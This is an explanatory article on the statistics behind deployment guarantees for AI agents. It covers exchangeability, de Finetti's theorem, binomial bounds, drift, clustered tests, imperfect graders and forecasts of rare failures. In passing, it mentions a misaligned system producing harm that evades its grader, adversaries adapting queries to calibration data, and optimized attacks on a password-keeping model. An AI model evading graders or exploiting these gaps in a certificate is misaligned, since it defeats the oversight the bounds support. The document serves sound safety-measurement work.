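# What i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions buy in deployment guarantees for AI systems, and how drift breaks them

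## What a deployment guarantee claims and what it assumes

A deployment guarantee uses the results of pre-release tests to bound how often an AI system will misbehave in use. A typical guarantee is "with 95% confidence, this agent breaks its rules in fewer than 1% of uses". An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools such as a browser or a company database, that carries out tasks on its own. Such a guarantee rests on assumptions about how the test outcomes relate to each other and to later use, and it can stop being true when something changes after the test.

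In the guarantee, "this agent" means the exact artifact the developer tested, including its model version, prompt, tools, settings and filters. An agent with a new prompt is a new artifact. "Breaks its rules" refers to violations, which are uses whose outcomes break a stated rule. Testers score each violation 1 and every other use 0. "Uses" requires a defined population: whose requests, in what languages, and through which product. The 1% is a bound on the deployed violation rate, the probability that a use drawn from actual deployment is a violation. The same agent can have different rates among different groups of users. The 95% is the confidence level, which people often misread.

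The example gives no period, but it should. A certificate is a stated bound with a confidence level, artifact, population and period, and it needs an end date because the other items can change. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies systems built from several agents, ties each guarantee to the distribution of tasks, the model versions and the way the components connect, so upgrading a model voids the certificate. The paper does not estimate how quickly a certificate decays when conditions drift more slowly. Regulators have sometimes simply set a period. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that each result counts as evidence for up to a year.

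### Independence and exchangeability

Bounds usually assume that outcomes are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This means that every outcome has the same distribution and none carries information about another. The standard example is repeated tosses of one coin. The coin may be bent, as long as heads has the same probability p on every toss and earlier tosses don't help predict the next. Any particular string of n tosses with k heads then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

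Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. Outcomes are exchangeable when reordering a sequence of them does not change its joint probability. For two cards from a shuffled deck, red then black has probability 26/52 × 26/51, or 13/51, and black then red has the same probability, so the colors are exchangeable. They are not independent, though, because a red first card lowers the chance of a red second card from 1/2 to 25/51.

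Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. In the coin example, the probability of a sequence depends only on the number of heads, not on their positions. But not every exchangeable sequence is i.i.d., as the card example shows.

Dependence can be much stronger than it is with cards. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives essentially this example. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Somebody picks one at random, out of sight, and tosses it twice. Two heads have probability 0.41, two tails also 0.41, and the mixed results 0.09 each. The tosses are exchangeable because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely. But a first head raises the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it suggests that the coin is the one that favours heads. An observer who knew which coin it was would learn nothing about the second toss from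 the first. Mixing distributions in this way usually destroys independence, but it always preserves exchangeability (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) observes that random subsampling from any fixed dataset is enough to make the sampled examples exchangeable, however the dataset was collected. A deployment guarantee also covers uses outside the dataset, so it requires those later uses to belong to the same exchangeable sequence as the tests. The paper lists cases where this assumption fails, including when a developer updates the agent after calibration and when an adversary chooses queries after seeing the calibration data.

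### De Finetti's theorem

The hidden coin turns out to be the general case. In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. It behaves as if chance first picked a rate p, once, and then produced all the outcomes independently at that rate. In the form that Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives it, lightly rewritten:

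P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

Here k is the number of ones among x₁, …, xₙ, and μ is a probability distribution over rates between 0 and 1. The integral averages the coin formula from above over μ. For the two coins, μ puts weight 1/2 on 0.9 and 1/2 on 0.1, so two heads have probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, as before. An i.i.d. sequence is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one value.

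The rate p, called the latent rate, is unknown, but once it is fixed, the sequence behaves as i.i.d. Kirsch's proof shows that the share of ones among the first N outcomes converges, as N grows, to a quantity with distribution μ. For an AI system whose outcomes are exchangeable, the latent rate is therefore the share of uses that would be violations if the sequence went on forever. The distribution μ may describe an actual random choice, such as one between two coins, or someone's uncertainty about a rate that is already settled. The formula is the same in both cases. Exchangeability alone is a weak basis for a guarantee because it puts no restriction on μ.

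The word "infinite" is necessary. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) repeats a standard counterexample: two outcomes, exactly one of which is a 1, with both orders equally likely. They are exchangeable, yet no μ reproduces them. In any mixture with an average rate of 1/2, the probability of two ones is the average of p², which is at least 1/4, but here it is zero. Shafer and Vovk note that such exceptions disappear as the number of exchangeable outcomes grows. The infinite version is a sensible idealisation for a system with millions of uses.

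### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any post-testing change in the inputs, the link between inputs and violations, or the artifact. It makes the uses that the guarantee is supposed to cover differ from what was tested, even if the testing was flawless.

Inputs can change after testing. Suppose a customer-service agent breaks its rules in 0.2% of billing questions and 4% of refund requests. The developer tests it on a mix of 90% billing questions and 10% refund requests, where the overall violation rate is 0.58%. Then the company sells a faulty product, and refund requests rise to 30% of the traffic, which raises the violation rate to 1.34%. A 1% bound that held for the test mix no longer holds, although neither the agent nor its rules changed. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) calls this data drift.

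Total variation distance measures the size of such a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Billing questions fell from 90% to 70% and refund requests rose from 10% to 30%, so the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap.

Even a small distance, though reassuring in principle, is hard to use in practice. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies licenses under which a predictive model may stand in for experiments when researchers choose among candidate designs. At a distance of 0.033, its worst-case bound already allowed a failure rate of 100%. Measured failure rates rose far more gently, first passing the licensed ceiling of 20% at a distance of about 0.2 and reaching 27% at 0.39. These results are encouraging, but they come from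 only twelve fitted models in one application. The paper also concedes that the distance usually can't be observed in practice, and it recommends treating a license as void once drift occurs and earning it again.

The link between inputs and violations can change while the inputs stay the same, which is usually called concept drift. If the company extends its refund window from 30 days to 60, an agent that grants a refund on day 45 no longer breaks the rules, and an agent that refuses one now does. The facts an agent relies on can also change. *EA-Graph* (2026) deals with coding agents that store claims about software after checking them. A stored claim can be complete and correctly retrieved but false because the software has since changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies of clinical prediction models in which data drift and concept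 drift significantly degraded performance when nobody recalibrated or revalidated the models.

The artifact itself can also change, sometimes without the knowledge of the company that deploys it. Many companies rent a language model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers updating model weights, safety policies and infrastructure behind an unchanged API address. As an example, it reports that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The paper says this happened without any version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions compared were explicitly different, so the fall is poor evidence for silent changes.

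Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal range. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 involved models with openly published weights, which users might have expected to be more stable. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in these probabilities does not necessarily change the violation rate. The results do show that the system behind a fixed name is often not exactly the one that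 somebody tested.

Facchini measured how an audit result changed over a year. In the audit, language models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile and decided how much to invest. In September 2025 the models favoured founders from elite universities. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, still answered under the same name. Given byte-identical prompts, it showed the same preference at about four fifths of the original size, and its overall pattern of bias differed significantly. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", where the provider alters how it serves the same model, from "product drift", where it replaces or removes the model, and reads the GPT-4.1 result as version drift. This is an interpretation, because the 2025 run did not record which model the provider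 served, and its identity is inferred from the collection code. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed, but their tracking overlapped with only the first few months of the year between Facchini's two runs.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% in the opening claim describes the procedure that produced the bound. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, drawing a fresh sample of uses and computing a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be true. The claim does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this agent's violation rate is below 1%, because any single bound is either true or false. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory behind such bounds, asked whether one could attach the 95% to an interval already computed, and replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

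In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use a deliberately silly procedure to show the difference between how often a procedure is right and the probability that a particular result is right. The procedure takes two measurements of a continuous quantity. If the first is larger, it returns an interval containing all real numbers, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. Before the measurements, the interval has a 50% chance of containing the true mean, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Afterwards everyone can see whether the interval contains the mean, so 50% is no longer a sensible probability that it does.

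Even with a realistic procedure that has 95% confidence, more than 5% of the certificates issued can be false. Suppose 100 agents are tested, 80 with violation rates just above the 1% limit and 20 with rates close to zero. The procedure may wrongly certify 5% of the bad agents, which is 4. If it also certifies all 20 good ones, 4 of the 24 certificates, or one in six, are false. If all 100 agents had been bad, about 5 would still have been certified, and every certificate would have been false. The guarantee holds in both cases because it only limits how often bad agents are certified.

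To calculate the probability that a particular certified agent is safe, one needs to know how common safe agents were before the test. This is a distribution over rates, and it plays the same role as μ in de Finetti's formula. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised the point when Neyman first presented the theory, and asked whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Neyman's method needs no such distribution, but it controls only how often the procedure errs and assigns no probability to the individual case. The misreading persists, and the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

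The 95% confidence level also depends on how the developer drew the sample. The standard procedure for counts of violations is the binomial bound, an upper limit on the violation rate computed from k violations in n tests. Its confidence level is correct only if the tests were independent and had the same violation rate as future uses.

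## An agent that passes 300 tests without a violation

A developer runs a customer-service agent on 300 tasks, and it breaks no rules. It may still break them in deployment. An agent that breaks its rules in 0.5% of uses would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against a rate that low. It is much stronger evidence against a rate of 2%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 only about once in 430 attempts. The binomial bound uses this reasoning to set an upper limit on the violation rate at a stated confidence level.

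### Deriving the bound

Suppose each test independently has probability p of being a violation. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper limit U is the rate at which this probability reaches α, where α is 1 minus the confidence level, or 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 300 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate, U, is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.994%. If the rate were higher, all 300 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time, so the developer rules out higher rates.

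If k of the n tests are violations, the same reasoning applies to the probability of a result at least this good. Writing Bin(n, U) for the number of violations in n independent tests at rate U, the limit solves

P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests are the violations. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and it gives the formula for a clean test. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934.

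The 95% confidence level holds whatever the true violation rate p is. The bound is false only when U is below p, which happens only when the count k is so low that an agent with rate p would produce k or fewer violations less than 5% of the time. The counts that meet this condition are the largest such count and every count below it. Their combined probability is below 5%, so the bound is false in fewer than 5% of repetitions.

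The bound usually fails much less often than its stated error rate, because the number of violations observed can only be a whole number. With a true violation rate of 2% and 300 tests, the bound fails only if the developer sees zero violations or one, which happens 1.7% of the time. This is why *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as exact but conservative.

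These are the upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Tests | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.57% | 2.08% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.158% | 0.210% |

A single violation in 300 tests raises the limit by more than half. A developer who wants to claim a violation rate below 1% needs 299 tests with no violations, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

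In the first column, U is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This "rule of three" gives 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. It is slightly conservative, giving 15% for 20 clean tests when the exact limit is 13.9%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in medicine with a 1983 article on interpreting studies in which no patient had the complication of interest. The same arithmetic applies to the agent's test and to a drug trial with no serious side effects among 300 patients.

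Many statistical packages return a two-sided interval by default, which allows 2.5% for error in each direction. After 300 clean tests, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%, so a developer who uses it can't claim a violation rate below 1%, although the one-sided calculation supports that claim.

### Other error bars

The most familiar error bar comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a bell curve. If a proportion p̂ of N tests end in a violation, the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). When there are no violations, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and also simulate less extreme cases. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated test results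 from them. With 100 tests, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues still advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because they consider it too wide in practice. They prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly reports that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian one, gave the best trade-off between width and accuracy on synthetic pass/fail data.

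That is good advice for comparing models on a benchmark but less good for certificates. These studies favor intervals that are right often enough across many possible rates, whereas a certificate should be right often enough at whatever rate the agent actually has. After 300 clean tests, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys limit is about 0.64%. If the true rate is 0.7%, the agent will still pass all 300 tests 12% of the time, and the limit will be false each time. The binomial bound is false at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. That guarantee requires a wider interval, which seems worthwhile for a release decision.

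### The agent and its inputs

The promise depends on six conditions, and the arithmetic cannot reveal whether any of them holds.

The artifact must stay unchanged throughout the test. Suppose test 120 is a violation, the developer rewrites the prompt, and the remaining 180 tests pass. The new artifact has 180 clean tests, so its limit is 1.65%. Rerunning the first 120 does not bring the total back to 300, because the developer wrote the new prompt after seeing those results, and passing the same tests reveals little about how the agent will handle unseen requests.

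The test inputs must be a random sample from the deployment population. The customer-service agent described earlier had a violation rate of 1.34% once refund requests rose to 30% of its traffic. A developer who draws 300 tests from that traffic has a 1.7% chance of seeing no violations. If all 300 tests are billing questions, perhaps because those were easiest to write, the violation rate on the tests is 0.2%. The agent then has a 55% chance of passing them all, in which case the developer would certify a violation rate below 1% when the rate in deployment is 1.34%.

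A test set may need to match the wording of real requests as well as their topics. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B answered one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, harmfully an estimated once in eight million tries, but it answered the worst rewording harmfully 28% of the time. A test set written by three employees in the same careful English is therefore a poor substitute for logged requests from real users, even if it covers the same subjects in the same proportions.

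### Thirty templates with ten near-copies each

The outcomes must be independent. Test sets often break this condition because writing 300 different tasks takes a lot of work. A developer might write 30 templates and produce ten versions of each by changing the customer's name and the order number. If the agent handles all ten versions of a template alike, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests. The limit for 30 tests without a violation is 9.5%, nearly ten times the 0.994% that the formula gives for 300. An agent that fails on 9% of templates would pass the whole set 5.9% of the time.

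Real near-copies are usually similar but not identical. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of copies per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten copies per template and a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit on the violation rate is roughly 5.3%. But a set of tests with no violations gives no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same.

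The usual correction for clustered data fails for the same reason. It adds to the squared standard error a term for each pair of outcomes in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tests i and j that share a template, each outcome y is 1 or 0, and ȳ is the average outcome. If every test passes, every outcome equals the average, so the correction is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with mixed results, intervals with this correction missed their stated confidence level on small test sets.

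A safer method is to treat each template as one unit, count it as a violation if any of its ten versions produces one, and compute the bound for 30 units. This bound is valid whatever the correlation within a template, provided that the templates are independent draws from what users ask. The sample size falls from 300 to 30, but little information is lost because the versions of a template are near-copies. Grouping doesn't help when all 300 tests share one hidden cause that may differ in deployment, because then there is only one group.

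### Stopping rules and picking winners

The developer must fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, they could keep restarting until 299 tests in a row come out clean, which any agent with a violation rate below 100% will eventually manage. Extending the test after a violation also weakens the guarantee, even when done in good faith. Suppose the developer plans 299 tests, extends to 473 if there has been one violation, and extends again to 628 if there have been two. Each of these totals, taken alone, supports a claim that the violation rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. But an agent with a rate of exactly 1% now has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.3% of the time, so the actual confidence level is under 91%. A developer who wants the option of extending can write it into the plan and use stricter limits at each stage. Anytime-valid tests suit repeated checking of live data because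 they remain valid however often the results are checked.

The artifact must not be the best of many candidates judged on the same tests. If 20 versions of a prompt all have a true violation rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests cleanly. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%. A developer who reports only the winner and its 0.994% limit would then publish a limit below the true rate most of the time.

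One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 99.75% confidence, and the limit after 300 clean tests rises to 1.98%. Lowering it to 1% again takes 597 clean tests per candidate, about twice as many. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which chooses among thresholds for when a language model should act and when it should abstain, uses this correction to test all of the thresholds at once. The correction is valid even when the candidates' results are correlated, as they will be if the same difficult request makes several of them fail.

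The other remedy is to choose on one set of tests and certify on another. *READY or Not* (2026), which studies when companies can safely deploy agents, selects a confidence threshold on a development set and freezes it. The agent handles cases above the threshold on its own, and people review the rest. The paper computes a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit from 375 held-out cases, using only those the agent accepted. The reported success rate of the whole system also includes an assumed success rate for the human reviewers, which the confidence level does not cover. For the 20 prompts, a fresh set of 300 tests for the winner alone restores the full 95% confidence. This requires far fewer tests than the correction, so it is usually the better choice, as long as the developer does not go back to the other 19 when the winner fails.

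### A grader that misses violations

Finally, the scores must be right. Reading 300 transcripts is slow, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Suppose it misses 20% of violations, at random, and never raises a false alarm. The bound then applies only to the rate of detected violations, which is 80% of the real rate. Dividing 0.994% by 0.8 gives a limit of 1.24% on the real rate. To support a claim that the real rate is below 1%, the developer needs 373 tests with no detected violations.

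This is a mild penalty, but it assumes that the developer knows the grader's miss rate. The classifier study mentioned above, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, gives an example in which a model finds 264 of 300 instances that people had identified, or 88%. The 95% interval for the share it would find in general runs from 84.3% to 91.7%. A cautious developer should use the lower end and also allow for the chance that either estimate is wrong. Splitting the 5% error equally between the grader's hit rate and the agent's tests gives a limit of about 1.45% on the agent's violation rate. Measuring the hit rate also requires a few hundred known violations, and an agent that rarely breaks its rules produces too few. Developers have to stage violations or collect them from weaker agents, and the grader may find those easier to spot.

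Angell and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that evades the grader. The grader's misses would then not be random, so its hit rate on ordinary violations would be irrelevant, and no adjustment to the formula would fix this.

False alarms are less dangerous because they only make the limit too high. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outcomes will report about three violations in 300 of them, enough to push the limit above 2.5%. People can check the three flagged transcripts in an afternoon, but to find violations the grader missed, they would have to read the other 297.

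### From a rate to a count

A correct bound can still allow many failures when a system is heavily used. After 3,000 tests without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1%, and the lower limit is zero, as it always is when no failure has appeared. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major limitation of the Clopper–Pearson method. At one million uses a day, the test result is compatible with an expected total of anywhere from zero to about 1,000 violations a day.

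The count also depends heavily on what the developer calls a violation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts and applied three definitions of failure: harmful output only, harmful output or a failure to refuse, and either of these or gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses. Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.1%. If a million daily uses resembled the test prompts, counting gibberish would add about 61,000 failures a day for GPT-OSS and hardly any for Gemma.

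For some behaviors, even one failure is too many. If a system is used a million times a day, keeping the expected number of failures below one a day requires a failure rate below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about three million tests without a failure. Safety evidence for self-driving cars is slow to gather for the same reason, with miles driven in place of tests. A developer who can't run that many tests has to get more information from each one.

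Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the change. The estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x), where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the answer's probabilities under the original and altered models. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the exact binomial bound does not apply because the weighted outcomes are no longer zeros and ones.

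### Forecasting rare failures

Another approach is to measure how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01% will almost certainly look safe if someone tries it once. Repeated sampling shows how common such queries are. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

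Jones and colleagues developed a method to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a small test. It converts each test query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which keeps the order but spreads out the small values. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score. Extending the line to a share of one in n gives the forecast for n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

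Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and under a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the riskiest query is then about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries, each tried once, would probably have produced no violations.

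The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to extract information about it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful output, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum for four Claude models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be far lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

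The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the overall accuracy figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method does not indicate which forecasts are the inaccurate ones.

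Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, this risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when every pᵢ is low. They used 1,000 queries to forecast the risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce the behavior more than half the time.

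All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

Later evidence is mixed. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random, estimated risks on 30% of them, and closely predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. That was an easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using 85,601 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset's moderation data marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low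 for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual maximum probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

The method can also overestimate. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, including reply length and general toxicity, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores. The error depends on the behavior, the model and the size of the test set, so a developer can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

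The most damaging error comes from a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A set of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time. When the test has no attacks, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and no line fitted through them can predict the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a very small change in the inputs can make the forecast arbitrarily wrong. If two in every million deployed inputs are of a new and dangerous kind, the violation rate rises by at most 0.0002 percentage points, but the worst case may be far from the forecast.

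Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risks follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first training runs produced models that mostly replied with asterisks, but a gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Any model fine-tuned this way is a new model and needs 300 tests of its own.

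## Outcomes that share a hidden cause

Grouping related tests does not help when a single hidden cause affects all of them and may be different in deployment.

Suppose the developer sells the customer-service agent to many online shops. Four shops in five store purchase dates in the order the agent expects, and the agent never breaks its rules in those shops. The other shops put the day before the month. The agent misreads some of these dates and grants refunds outside the permitted window, so 10% of its uses there are violations. Nobody has noticed the problem, so to the developer a shop's violation rate looks like a random draw that gives 0 with probability 0.8 and 10% with probability 0.2. The draw happens once per shop, so every use in a shop has the same violation rate, which is the shop's latent rate in de Finetti's theorem.

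The average rate across shops is 2%. The table compares 300 uses in one randomly chosen shop with 300 uses of an agent that has an independent 2% chance of breaking its rules in each use, in every shop.

| | Same 2% rate everywhere | Rate of 0 or 10%, depending on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of no violations | 0.23% | 80% |
| Chance of 15 or more | about 0.1% | 20% |
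| Chance that the next use is a violation, after a violation on the first use | 2% | 10% |

The expected number is the same, but no shop is likely to see six violations. A shop has either none or about 30.

The correlation between two uses in the same shop is only 0.08, but it applies to all 44,850 pairs among the 300 uses. By the approximation given earlier for near-copies of a template, 300 tests in one shop are worth about 12 independent tests as evidence about the average rate. A developer can't detect this from the test results, because violations within any one shop occur independently at a constant rate and so show no unusual streaks or clusters.

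### What exchangeability buys

Exchangeability is very useful when the developer tests and deploys the agent in the same shop. If the tests and all later uses belong to one infinite exchangeable sequence, they share a latent rate, and the binomial bound holds for that rate. For any fixed rate the outcomes are i.i.d., so the bound is false at most 5% of the time, and this remains true on average over all possible rates. The developer doesn't need to know how rates vary between shops, or even that date formats matter. In this example the bound is false at most 1% of the time, because it can only fail in the one shop in five that has the problem.

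The exchangeable sequence has to include the later uses. In *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2023) derive limits on a model's future errors by assuming that the calibration data and future data are exchangeable together. For an infinite sequence, their limit uses the same binomial formula as for i.i.d. data, but they caution that it must be interpreted more carefully when the data are only exchangeable.

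In the shop example, 300 clean tests give a 95% limit of 0.994%, which is almost always right for the tested shop. Suppose the developer instead publishes it as a limit on the average rate across all shops, which is really 2%. Four shops in five have 300 clean tests, so the published limit is false about 80% of the time.

The developer may instead test in one shop and deploy in another, chosen independently. The tests are still exchangeable with one another, but the new shop has its own latent rate. With probability 0.8, the test shop has no date problem and the limit is 0.994%. With probability 0.2, the new shop has the problem and its rate is 10%. Both happen 16% of the time, and the limit is then too low by a factor of ten. If both shops have the problem, the limit can also fail by chance, which adds at most 0.2 percentage points. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore false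 about 16% of the time.

More tests in the same shop do not help. With 30,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 0.01%, but the next shop still has a 20% chance of a 10% violation rate.

Continuous testing doesn't protect against this either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an example in which one fair coin decides in advance whether every mission in a run succeeds or every mission fails, so the average success rate over runs is 50%. A sequential test is meant to wrongly certify a rate above 50% at most 5% of the time, but here it does so in half of all runs, after eight successes in a row. The certificate is right about the current run, in which every mission will succeed, but wrong about the average over runs.

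The "shop" can stand for anything that stays the same during the test but may change later, such as the month, the language of the requests or the provider's servers. The original shop also counts as a new setting if it moves to another database.

### Sampling settings as well as uses

The developer can fix this by drawing many settings at random. If it runs one test in each of 300 randomly chosen shops, every test has its own draw of the latent rate. The outcomes are then i.i.d. with a violation rate of 2%, and the chance of seeing no violations in all 300 tests is only 0.23%. The binomial bound now applies to the average rate across shops.

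The agent can still do badly at a group of shops without the average showing it. To find these shops, the developer needs to run several tests at each one. At a shop with a 10% violation rate, 50 tests find at least one violation 99.5% of the time. As with the templates, each shop's 50 tests then count as a single test. If the developer tests 59 shops this way (2,950 tests in total) and all of them pass, the 95% confidence limit on the share of shops that would fail such a set of 50 tests is 4.95%. If the developer tests only one shop and it passes, the same formula gives a limit of 95%, however many tests the developer runs there.

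This works only for settings that already exist. The developer can sample this year's shops and server versions but not next year's.

### Finite pools

When outcomes share a hidden cause, violations cluster. Sampling without replacement from a finite pool has the opposite effect, because each violation drawn leaves fewer in the pool.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 logged requests contains 20 that lead to violations, and the developer tests 300 chosen at random. The outcomes are exchangeable, but the number of violations follows the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. With K bad requests in a pool of N, the probability of finding k of them in n tests is

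P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

The chance of finding none is about 0.07%, compared with 0.23% for independent tests at a rate of 2%.

No mixture of i.i.d. sequences can produce this pattern exactly, because the covariance of two outcomes in a mixture equals the variance of the latent rate, which is never negative. In a finite pool with both good and bad requests, the covariance is always negative. The earlier two-item counterexample is the extreme case.

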